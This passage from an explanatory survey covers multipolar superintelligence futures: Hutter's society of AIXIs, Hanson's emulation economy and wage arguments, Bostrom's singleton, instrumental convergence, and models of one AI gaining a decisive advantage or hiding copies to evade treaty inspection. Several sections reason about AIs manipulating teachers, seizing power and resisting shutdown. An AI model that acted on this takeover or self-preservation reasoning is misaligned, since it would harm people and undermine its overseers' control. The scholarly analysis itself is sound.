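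Hutter expected insiders who wanted more computing power to outcompete the rest. This competition would make the survivors more intelligent until they were as close to AIXI as their hardware allowed, resulting in "a society of AIXIs". Because AIXI is exactly defined, researchers could in principle prove theorems about how the members of this society would behave.

He listed questions that such theorems might answer and guessed at some of the answers. An AIXI would probably trust a teacher but also manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. It would probably not tamper with its own reward, the equivalent of taking drugs, because dying early would reduce its total reward. It would probably copy itself if it thought the copies would serve its goals. He left other questions open, including how AIXIs would get on with one another.

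Competition might not lead to this society. Hutter noted that bacteria survive and replicate very well without much intelligence, so specialised programs that use few resources might outcompete general ones that use many. He also set aside worlds under a single mind or tight central control, where evolutionary pressure would work differently.

No computer can carry out the calculation that defines AIXI, though an unreachable ideal may still be a useful guide, as perfect play is in chess. A more serious problem is that the definition places AIXI outside its own world, so it can't take into account that an event in that world might rewrite its program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

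AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so it never considers a world that contains another AIXI. In a literal society of AIXIs, no member could have a correct theory of any other.

Game theorists call a general form of this the *grain-of-truth problem*. To be sure of learning how others behave, a player has to start by giving some probability to the strategies they actually use. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies the other might follow, and each works out the best response to that list. If Ann's best response isn't on Bob's list, he can add it. But adding it may change his own best response to one that isn't on Ann's list, and if she adds that one, hers may change again.

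Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, escape the loop with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Because a program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, the oracle sometimes has to answer at random. Players with access to the oracle can hold consistent beliefs about one another. Even if they don't know the rules of the game, they can settle close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They do this by repeatedly picking a theory of their situation at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acting for a while as if it were true. A program can approximate such strategies more and more closely, but it can't compute how close it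 is.

Hutter had hoped for this kind of theorem about a society, but it doesn't determine what the society would be like. Long games usually have many equilibria, including some where the players cooperate and others where they stay hostile forever.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Hutter, puts the agent inside its world by making it predict its own actions as well as its observations. The agent can then treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In standard game theory, each player should defect, because that gives a higher score whatever the other player does. But a player who expects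 an exact copy to make the same choice is choosing between 3 and 1, and should cooperate.

The copies need not be perfect. If p is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. If the reasoning is sound, large families of copied insiders might cooperate among themselves without contracts or police, at least until different experiences made them too different from one another.

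Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' behaviour converges to a state in which each agent acts almost as well as possible given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be wrong, and behaviour reflects the agents' real similarities only under further conditions. The theory also gives a reason to expect similarity, because it gives more weight to worlds with short descriptions, and a world whose inhabitants resemble one another has a shorter description.

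Hutter's insiders are supposed to compete for faster computers, an important feature that these ideal agents still lack. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. An agent with that much power has no obvious use for a faster computer. Wyeth and Hutter call the need for unlimited processing power a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement.

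### The value of a copied life

Hutter expected cheap copying of minds to change society long before any singularity. People could also modify the copies, run them at different speeds and design new minds for particular jobs, so he expected life to become far more diverse.

Hutter also expected life to lose value. People take risks in computer games because they can start again, and an insider with yesterday's backup might try a dangerous sport for the same reason. He predicted that governments would stop paying his salary once a digital version of him could do the same research almost for free. He thought that if minds were abundant or had backups, it might be ethically acceptable to freeze them, experiment on them or kill them, and laws against doing so might never appear. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson agreed that people value life less when it is cheap.

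But an insider with a backup loses a day instead of everything when she dies, whereas abundance only makes her easier for other people to replace. Without a backup, she loses as much by dying as she would if she were unique. Hutter also said he believed that any sufficiently intelligent software would be conscious, which makes it harder to treat such minds like ordinary files. He may still be right about what would happen, since somebody would have to pay for the hardware under any law against switching minds off.

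## Hanson on what economics would still predict

Hutter's prediction that governments would stop paying his salary is an economic one. It assumes only that a copy of Hutter would be cheap and that the government would prefer to save money, so it holds whether the copy is as clever as he is or far cleverer. Hanson uses predictions of this kind to describe an entire future society.

The argument for trusting economic predictions about superintelligent minds starts from scarcity. Matter and energy are finite, so a computer fully occupied with one mind can't also run another, and however intelligent the minds are, there must be some way to decide who gets it. If they can trade, the computer will have a price. If some of them gain computers faster than the rest and use them to run more minds like themselves, minds of that kind will become common. These predictions don't depend on what the minds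 are thinking about. Economists already make predictions about people whose work they couldn't do. An economist who knows nothing about chip design can still predict that a fire at a large chip factory will raise the price of chips.

The reasoning does need several separate agents, and rules of ownership that they mostly keep. A singularity would guarantee neither.

### An economy of copied people

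In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) gives the most detailed forecast of this kind, about emulations, which he calls "ems". He assumes that engineers can make ems cheaply, then applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to many parts of their lives. When he has to pick a number, he picks the most likely one or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can copy an em and change its speed but can otherwise make only a limited set of tweaks. This lets him treat ems as people and use what social scientists know about people.

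His main figures rest on different assumptions:

| | Forecast | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speed | About 1,000 times human speed | Running costs rise in proportion to speed, and minds across a city need to talk without delays |
| Clans | Copies of 1,000 people earn most of the wages | Copying is cheap, and employers want the most productive originals |
| Size of a community | About a trillion | Past communities grew to roughly the square of their earlier size |
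| Cities | A few huge, dense ones | Virtual meetings remove most of the congestion |
| Doubling time of the economy | A month or less | Factories can make workers as fast as they make machines |

The speed of light limits how far apart fast minds can be and still hold a conversation. People can talk comfortably if the delay is shorter than their reaction time, roughly a tenth of a second. For a mind a thousand times faster, that becomes a tenth of a millisecond, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the greatest distance at which such minds can meet well in virtual reality. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres.

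A clan is all the copies of one original person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that Hanson expects each clan to have billions or even trillions of members. Members trust one another more than identical twins do, so the clan borrows money, accepts legal liability and negotiates over pay as a unit.

The trillion comes from Hanson's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015). Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50 people, farmers in villages of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in metropolitan areas of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, and squaring a million gives a trillion. This is the weakest figure in the table because it extrapolates from three cases, with no explanation of why the sizes should follow this pattern.

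Hanson's forecast about cities depends on congestion. Doubling a city's population today raises output per person by about 10%, but also raises congestion costs per person by 34%. Minds that meet over a cable don't sit in traffic, so they could keep the extra output and avoid most of those costs. The limit would then be heat, and Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half of a city's volume.

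Growth in Hanson's model comes from manufacturing workers as well as from new inventions. If a factory doubles its machines but not its workers, its output rises by only about 26% in a standard textbook model where machines account for a third of production. Doubling the workers too would double output, but training people takes decades. Once factories can make workers, the whole economy can grow about as fast as factories can copy themselves, which Hanson estimates would take a few weeks. He gets a similar figure by extending the past jumps in growth rates. The factory argument doesn't require minds to speed up, unlike the doubling argument that Hutter quotes, and Hanson thinks faster minds would add little to the growth rate.

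If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 17 million times larger after two years. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it, though a typical emulation would experience that time as one or two thousand years.

Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work. An emulation copies itself at the start of its working day, and the copy does a job that may take an hour of its own time, then ends or retires. Hanson thinks emulations would see this less as a death than as a part of their lives that they chose not to remember. He also argues that one vote per emulation would work badly in elections, but that votes weighted by speed might be feasible with intrusive monitoring. If running costs are proportional to speed, nobody could gain votes by replacing one fast mind with a thousand slow ones, although more hardware would still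 bring more votes.

### Why wages would fall to the price of hardware

Suppose that an hour of an emulated lawyer's time costs $2 in hardware, energy and cooling. There are 1,000 such lawyers at first, and one more hour of their work is worth $50 to clients. Anyone who makes another copy can therefore collect up to $48 an hour more than it costs to run. As the copies multiply, they take on less and less valuable work. Say that the value of an extra hour halves each time the number of lawyers quadruples:

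| Lawyers | Value of one more hour | Gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $48 |
| 4,000 | $25 | $23 |
| 16,000 | $12.50 | $10.50 |
| 64,000 | $6.25 | $4.25 |
| 256,000 | $3.13 | $1.13 |
| 625,000 | $2 | nothing |

Copying stops being profitable when there are 625,000 lawyers and the wage has fallen to $2. Clients then spend 25 times as much on lawyers as they did at the start, but each lawyer earns just enough to keep running.

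Now suppose the lawyers are twice as good, so an hour of their work is worth twice as much in every row of the table. Copying continues until there are 2.5 million of them, and the wage is still $2. In this example, greater ability increases the number of minds but not their pay.

Wages would still fall if most of the lawyers refused low pay. If 999 clans insisted on $10 an hour and one accepted $2, that clan could supply all 625,000 lawyers. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once copies of 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks. Strong global rules on copying could prevent this, but he thinks they would need surveillance that is hard to manage. He notes that most people before the industrial era, and almost all animals, have lived near subsistence. Emulations would not be hungry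 or ill, and their virtual surroundings could be luxurious, though they might work 12 hours of each subjective day.

A biological lawyer who needs $15 an hour to live could not compete. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in the chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared workers to horses. Carriages made horses more useful, but cars later replaced them. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he assumed cheap substitutes for people, little regulation and strong property rights. Human wages would then fall to about the price of the substitute, and capital would earn all the income. Hanson, by contrast, expects wages to make up a larger share of income. Much of this difference is a matter of definition, because Hanson counts a copied mind as a worker and Bostrom counts it as capital.

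The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that smart machines will always complement people. He gives the example of a doctor whose work seemed to him largely that of a friend, persuader and motivational coach. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that a person who is better at everything still gains by leaving some tasks to others. The usual example is a lawyer who types faster than her secretary but hires him anyway, because her time is worth more in court. But if she could copy herself for $2 an hour, she would have a copy do the typing instead. Cowen's argument works better for jobs like the doctor's, where customers may be paying for human company.

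In a comment under an exchange between Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016), Bill Woolsey noted that wages fell in Malthus's theory because people wanted sex and had children as a result, and he asked who would want ever more emulations. In the example of the lawyers, anyone who profits from one more copy would want it. The question is harder to answer for the economy as a whole, because rich owners could spend their profits on something other than hardware.

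### Which aims would survive

One answer to Woolsey is that selection would leave most of the hardware with the owners who prefer it. Hutter applied this reasoning to the agents themselves. He expected people to try out many goals in the first machines, then lose control as machines built more machines. Whatever those goals were, the agents that sought computing power would soon outcompete the rest, as in his society of AIXIs. They would use up whatever computing power there was, so it would stay scarce.

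The process can be fast and peaceful. Suppose that 1% of agents spend everything they earn on copies of themselves and double in number every month. The other 99% spend half their income on music and holidays, and double every two months. After two years, the first kind make up about 98% of the population, even though both kinds have grown enormously.

Hutter thought that agents would limit their hostility only when it served their interests. He noted that economic competition has largely replaced war because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. He expected such a world to be neither heaven nor hell.

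The argument holds only if copies inherit their parents' aims and resources are turned into copies. Software can pass on aims more exactly than animals do. Whether resources are turned into copies depends partly on the rules about who provides for new minds. *Superintelligence 17* explains Bostrom's point that if new minds receive a share from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short. If parents have to provide for their own offspring, agents that make few copies can stay rich, but they would still become a tiny minority, as the music lovers did.

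Bostrom worried mainly that such competition might eliminate humour, art, play and even consciousness. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he pointed out that the first three may have spread among our ancestors partly because they showed off health and skill. In a different economy they might only waste time, since an agent that wanted to prove its wealth or ability could pay for an audit instead. He also imagined emulations replacing parts of their own minds with standard modules whenever a module did the job more cheaply. An emulation might buy a module for arithmetic first, then language, then planning, until nothing conscious remained.

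In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared one possible outcome to a Disneyland without children. The society would be extremely rich and contain structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no being in it would be conscious or have a welfare that mattered.

The empty Disneyland is possible only if competition can remove consciousness and leave intelligence intact. If Hutter is right that any sufficiently intelligent software is conscious, this can't happen. But a conscious society could still be miserable, since competition might remove play and affection from its members' lives.

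Hanson is less worried, at least about emulations. He thinks minds are too complex for anyone to strip out a major human capacity, although inclinations towards art, sex or parenting may weaken. He also expects most emulations to think their lives are good, because productive people tend to be happier. But his argument about complexity holds only while engineers can't redesign minds, and he himself expects human-level AI software to arrive after the emulation economy has doubled many times.

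### Slaves and retirees

Caplan asked why the owners of emulations wouldn't enslave them. Hanson had argued that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the lawyer example, a slave who produces $2 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run earns the owner nothing. Hanson added that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work, and that they are not what motivates the most productive people today.

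Caplan replied in his exchange with Hanson on Econlib that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they did complex work quickly in fear of their lives. Owners of emulations would also know what each clan can do, so they could set demanding targets without punishing workers for missing impossible ones. Caplan's single example doesn't show that the scientists would have worked less well for pay. But Hanson's point about profits doesn't settle the matter either, because if terror raised output by even 10%, owners who used it could undercut those who didn't, and competition would spread the practice whether or not anyone got rich from it.

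Caplan's other question was whether people would keep their property. Hanson expects biological humans to own much of the new economy at first, and to live comfortably on investments that grow with it. He compares them to retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob, partly because both groups depend on the same laws and banks. Caplan thought this comparison ignored how fast emulations live. Suppose that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth. The chance that at least one of n generations does so is

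1 − 0.995^n

Caplan put the risk at about 40% per human year, but it would take about 100 generations to reach that level. If emulations run at Hanson's typical speed and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, a human year contains only 40 generations, and the risk is about 18% over one year and 33% over two. These figures treat the generations as independent. The total would be lower if early emulations made laws that made theft harder for later ones, and higher if each generation felt less attached to humans than the last.

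Caplan expects the second. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that emulations with human psychology would soon form a separate identity, and would greatly outnumber a class of owners who contributed nothing. In reply to the point about numbers, Hanson said that he had offered only a "reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. This is a large concession, because a year or two is a small part of most people's lives.

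Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about whether the economy would double every month. Caplan gave this a one-in-a-million chance even if emulations arrive, because faster growth would meet an accelerating series of obstacles, from zoning rules to shortages of raw materials. Hanson answered that farming and industry had eventually overcome their own obstacles, and that a city or nation might remove its own if doing so would let it quickly dominate the world. He said his book was mainly about what happens after that, so the doubling time doesn't predict how soon anyone would clear the obstacles.

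### If language models come first

Hanson expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human ability when brain emulations arrived. In a 2019 conversation that AI Impacts summarised, he still thought AI was too far away for building a field devoted to its risks to be useful. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but programs trained on text already hold conversations and write software. In *Welcome to the Decade of Em*, Ozyrus objected that Hanson had not anticipated transformers, the neural networks behind ChatGPT. Ozyrus suggested that a company might replace its marketing department by hiring another firm to set up a fleet of AI agents.

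Hanson's book lists faster progress in AI software as one possible variation on his scenario. He has also kept the forecast of rapid growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects a transition of about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. This is a reasonable reply about growth, because the growth argument requires workers that factories can make, whether or not they are copies of people. But those workers would have to do nearly all the work, because if even a small part of production still needed humans, the supply of humans would limit the rest.

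The wage argument also applies to language models, except that their owners collect the money. A language model needs no salary and does not have to agree to be copied, so the $2 in the example is just the price customers pay. The price might stay above $2 if fewer sellers competed. Hanson's example has 1,000 clans competing for work, but if three companies owned all the capable models, they could charge $10 an hour for something that cost them $2. Human workers would then compete with the $10 price.

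Much of the detail about daily life does not carry over to agents that are not emulated humans. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), found the book too conservative to deal with minds more unusual than emulations. Hanson bases his forecasts that the inhabitants will be religious, fall in love and retire after a few centuries on studies of humans. His estimate of their typical speed depends on human reaction times, and his forecast of cities assumes that minds want to meet. The millions of instances of one language model are roughly equivalent to a clan, but emulated clan members trust one another because they know their own character and remember the same childhood, a history that the instances lack.

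Selection would still operate, but on different traits. Companies make more copies of models that customers pay for, so the models that spread would be the ones customers like, regardless of any preferences the models might have. Hutter's argument would apply directly only once agents could earn money and buy their own hardware. Human owners' prospects would also change. Hanson's hope for them relies partly on emulations' gratitude and social ties to the people they came from, and Caplan's fear relies on human resentment of idle landlords. Both arguments are therefore of little use for predicting how agents without human psychology would treat human owners.

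## Whether one agent or one agreement would end the competition

Hanson's forecasts assume many competing agents, but Bostrom thinks competition at the highest level will probably end. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation.

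A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom's examples also include a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough agents follow the code and can recognise one another, the rest have a selfish reason to adopt it. If the code coordinates what the whole world does, it counts as a singleton even though nobody is in charge. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach.

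The inhabitants of a singleton could still trade, quarrel and vote. The top agency might be a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. Hanson's copied workers could live in such a world, and their wages could fall for the reasons he gives. But the agency could also limit copying or guarantee an income, and nobody could avoid its rules by moving elsewhere. To predict wages, an economist would first need to know what the agency wanted.

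Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nation-states and international organisations. But large units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires dissolved. Bostrom also argues that better surveillance and lie detection would make a single authority easier to maintain, and that a breakthrough in AI might let one group stop everyone else from catching up. He adds that cryptography might make central control harder.

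### How a lead could become permanent

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a lead in time becomes that large depends partly on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. The leader is about 19% ahead if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and might then be able to do things its rival can't resist.

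The leader would also have to use its greater ability to take control before the rival caught up. Winning elections or buying most of the world's computers would probably take years, but breaking into the rival's computers and corrupting its software might take days. A short lead would therefore matter most if attackers have the advantage in computer security.

### What the leader would want

An agent that could take over the world might not want to. Bostrom expects that such an agent would often want to, based on two general theses about goals. If they are right, people could predict roughly what a superintelligent agent would aim for even if they couldn't predict its plans.

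*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the *orthogonality thesis*, with some caveats. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might devote itself to curing diseases or to making paper clips, and its intelligence alone would not lead it to think paper clips were a silly thing to care about.

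In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis. He started with AIXI, which can be defined with any reward, and argued that physically possible superintelligent agents could also have almost any goal. He then argued that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

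Some philosophers think that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. If so, a sufficiently intelligent paper-clip maker would change its mind. But people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, so anyone who raises this objection has to explain why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

The physicist Max Tegmark raised the separate problem that a goal may stop making sense as an agent learns more. He imagined a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. If it discovers that there are no souls, it has to give up the goal or reinterpret it, and its programmers may not have decided how it should do so. In such cases greater intelligence does change what an agent wants, though not necessarily for the better.

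The orthogonality thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely a particular training method is to produce a paper-clip maker. It implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but not that a superintelligence would be hostile.

On its own, the thesis makes superintelligent agents harder to predict, because their goals could be almost anything. A second thesis narrows the range of likely behaviour. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from being changed. Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal.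 An agent whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to cure diseases both need computers, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

These intermediate goals are less useful when the final goal is small. An agent that wants to design one bridge by Friday would gain little from conquering the world, and trying to would probably make it miss the deadline. Even an agent with a huge goal might find it easier to rent computers than to seize them. Future machines also may not have stable final goals. People's goals often change, as when someone starts saving money to buy a house and ends up caring about the money itself. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to agents with large, open-ended goals and weak rivals than to superintelligent agents in general.

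### One winner or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term *polarity problem* for the question of how likely it is that a single superintelligence would end up in control, assuming that at least one power-seeking AGI exists. In a draft paper, they model two such systems. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can. A successful attack disables the follower permanently, and a completed defence always works. The leader becomes the only power if

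A < L + D

where A is the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, L is the follower's delay in starting, and D is the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. Both systems also take time to develop before they can attack or defend. The model gives them the same development time, so it cancels out.

Suppose the follower starts 15 days late and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, while the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack. The defence is ready on day 18 and the attack on day 30, so both systems survive. If the follower instead starts 60 days late and the attack takes 6 days, the leader wins easily. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that if each of these times could vary by a few days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

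They tentatively expect attacks to be faster to prepare than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. If a program has 100 security flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the one the attacker found. Even if each side finds 90, the attacker almost certainly knows of one that the defender has missed. The defender is safe only after finding all 100, which a superintelligent defender might do with enough time.

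Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the agents choose whether to attack. If the leader values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack when its chance of winning is above 50%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, that chance must be above 75%. If the leader's goals are so modest that peace is worth 90, and failure is still worth 0, it must be above 90%. An agent that isn't sure it is ahead also has more reason to defend, because a rival might disable it while it is preparing its own attack.

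More rivals make a single winner less likely. If the leader has a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating them all is about 35%. But the outcomes would not be independent if all ten ran on software with the same flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that a more varied population of AI systems would be harder to conquer.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think that several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then give humanity a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the agents would share human values. This again assumes that each AGI's chance is independent of the others'. If developers all used the same flawed training method, the whole population might be unfriendly.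 Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also die as bystanders in a long war between machines.

### Treaties and mergers

War destroys things that both sides want, so rational agents have a reason to make a deal instead. Suppose two agents are fighting over 100 units of resources. The war would destroy 20 units, and the stronger agent has a 60% chance of winning the rest. On average, the stronger would get 48 units from fighting and the weaker 32. Both would do better with any division that gave the stronger between 48 and 68 units.

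Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless assume that bargaining fails. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who identified two reasons why rational opponents might fight. Each may exaggerate its strength, so they can't agree on the odds of winning, and they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. If the weaker agent hands over 20 units today, the stronger one can attack tomorrow using those 20 units as well.

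States have this problem because they can't bind their future governments, and because a minister's promise reveals little about the minister's intentions. Software agents might do better by showing each other their code. An agent could be written to cooperate only if the other agent's program is identical to its own. Two copies of such an agent will cooperate. If one secretly edits its program so that it can cheat, the programs no longer match and the other stops cooperating.

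Instead of requiring an exact match, a more flexible agent could accept any program that it could prove would cooperate. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on such agents, which might cooperate where uncertainty about the other side would otherwise prevent it. They could also make large agreements easier to enforce, because the parties could test in advance whether everyone would carry out their part.

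Agents could go further and merge. Suppose one wants to build telescopes and another wants to plant forests. They could design a successor that spends 60% of its resources on telescopes and 40% on forests, watch each other at every step as they build it, and then hand over everything they own. Each would have to trust the successor, which it had helped to build, but would no longer need to trust the other original agent. Two countries that merge can't do this, because they have to staff the new government with people whose loyalties neither side can check.

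Inspection could fail because the program an agent shows might not be the one it runs, so inspectors would need to check its hardware as well as its code. The agent might also have a hidden copy elsewhere that hasn't signed the agreement, and ruling that out would require searching everywhere a copy could run. A joint successor doesn't solve the problem of hidden copies, since one of the founders might withhold some computers.

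An agent might also be able to read another agent's program without understanding it. Today's large AI models consist mostly of billions of numbers, and no general method can work out what every possible program will do. Agents that wanted to make treaties could adopt simpler designs that were easier to check, though this might make them less capable. But an agent that shows a rival its code also reveals its security flaws and the worst deal it would accept. A weaker agent might be especially reluctant to share its code, and it would also find it harder to notice a trick in the stronger agent's code.

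Better technology might reduce some of these difficulties. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom suggested that advanced agents might use mind-scanning and control over their own motivation to commit themselves permanently to an alliance. If war broke out, rival alliances would bid for uncommitted members, and those who joined the winning side early could be safe forever. He regarded the stable alliance left at the end as a kind of singleton, so reliable treaties could end the competition as completely as conquest would.

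### Whether several powers could last

Some people expect the competition to continue, without a conquest or a universal treaty. They argue that each round of self-improvement will probably take months, so a close rival would have time to respond. If improvements also become harder to find, rivals may narrow the leader's advantage.

Weaker powers could also unite against the leader. Suppose one agent has 40% of the world's power and two others have 30% each. The leader can beat either alone but not both together. If all three grow at the same rate, the balance can last indefinitely. But if the leader doubles its power every month and the others double theirs every two months, the leader will overtake the pair in about five weeks, so they would have to act before then.

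Alliances against a rising power have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. European states eventually combined to defeat Napoleon, but in ancient China the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another by 221 BC, despite their alliances against it. Software agents could exchange information and agree on a plan much faster than ancient kingdoms. But alliances that can commit permanently may also merge into larger and larger blocs, and the last two blocs would have the same reason to make a deal as any other pair of rivals.

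*Multipolar AI is Underrated* mostly argues that a plural order is desirable. It lists dangers of central control, including permanent commitment to the wrong values, stagnation, and fierce competition for power inside the organisation in charge. Bostrom had made a similar point about stagnation. If one of several states adopts ruinous policies, the others may overtake it and its people may leave, but neither can happen under a singleton. These are good reasons to want several powers, but they don't show that several powers would last.

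*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that an attempt to form a singleton could cause a catastrophic war instead of bringing stability. Rival states that believed one project was about to take over the world might attack it while they still could.

### Whether competition would choose the values

Bostrom wanted a singleton partly because of the selection argument, in which minds that use all their resources to grow outnumber those that also care about art, play and friendship. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he considered whether a society could prevent minds that care only about growth from arising. But some people alive today would gladly copy themselves without limit, and even exact copies change as they learn or exchange parts. He also considered changing the incentives, for example by taxing minds that care only about growth and subsidising the others.

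A country that adopted such taxes alone would produce less than its rivals and fall behind. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. The country might foresee this and drop the policy before any rival overtook it. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could maintain the policy, because it would have no rivals.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, questioned whether selection would work against these values at all. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first starts on its goal straight away, the second will expand faster and take nearly everything. The first agent should therefore gather resources too, and make people happy later. In the meantime the two agents behave alike, so selection can't favour one set of values over the other.

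According to Christiano, selection would favour patient agents. Investors who wait longer before they spend end up richer, and the most influential agents in a thousand years would be those whose predecessors had cared what would happen then. If he is right, Hutter could be correct that agents seeking computing power would take over, but we would still know little about what they would finally do with it.

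Christiano also explained why evolution has not worked like this so far. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so they had to evolve direct desires for things such as food and sex. Parents can't reliably pass on their values. Human organisations have a similar problem. For example, a charitable foundation has to hire new staff and gradually takes on their values. Machines might be able to make long-term plans and copy their goals exactly.

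Even a patient lineage might grow slightly more slowly than one that cares only about growth, because it would have to store its final goal and check that nothing had altered it. Suppose that both lineages start with one kilogram of machinery, and that the patient one completes 99 doublings for every 100 that its rival completes. After the rival has doubled n times, it is ahead by a factor of

2^(0.01n)

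This grows without limit, so in endless competition any disadvantage is eventually fatal, however small. But the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter, and one kilogram would become that much after about 176 doublings. The table shows the patient lineage's share of the total for three sizes of disadvantage:

| Growth disadvantage | Share after 50 doublings | Share after 176 doublings | Share after 10,000 doublings |
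|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 47% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 41% | 23% | almost nothing |
| 10% | 3% | 0.0005% | almost nothing |

With a disadvantage of 1%, the patient lineage would still own nearly a quarter of everything when the matter ran out, but with 10% it would have almost nothing. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep a value during the expansion.

Storing a goal for later should take few resources, since even a detailed description of a happy world would fill only a tiny part of a large machine's memory. Values that restrict how an agent grows would be a greater disadvantage. A lineage that refused to overwork its members would take longer to double each time, whatever it planned to do afterwards. Competition might therefore leave agents' goals for the distant future intact while eliminating kindness in the present.

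The copies would also have to keep the original's values. If 0.1% of a lineage lost its original goal at each doubling, about 84% would still have it after 176 doublings. With a 1% loss at each doubling, only 17% would. Bostrom expected error-correcting codes to make accidental copying mistakes negligible, but these codes would not prevent changes from learning or from combining parts of different minds.

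A related objection, from a commenter on Christiano's post, was that agents that keep their goals stable may be less efficient than agents that don't, and might lose before their patience helped them. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run unless it won some irreversible victory first. He agreed that he had not dealt with how values might change during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this well at more than 50% but less than 90%.

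Finally, the patient agents would need to be safe when they stopped growing. If their neighbours could still seize their resources, they would have to keep devoting some to defence, and lineages could keep replacing one another long after all the matter had an owner. The right-hand column of the table would then apply. A singleton could protect the patient agents' property, and so could a lasting balance of power in which defence was easier than attack.

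## Superintelligence as a society of people and machines

Bostrom's singleton and its rivals are usually imagined as separate from the people they might rule. On another view, superintelligence will belong to organised groups that include people. No single person can design and build an airliner, but a company can, because each of its thousands of engineers understands a small part. In the same way, companies, governments and research groups might become superintelligent as they take on more machines.

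### Intelligence amplification

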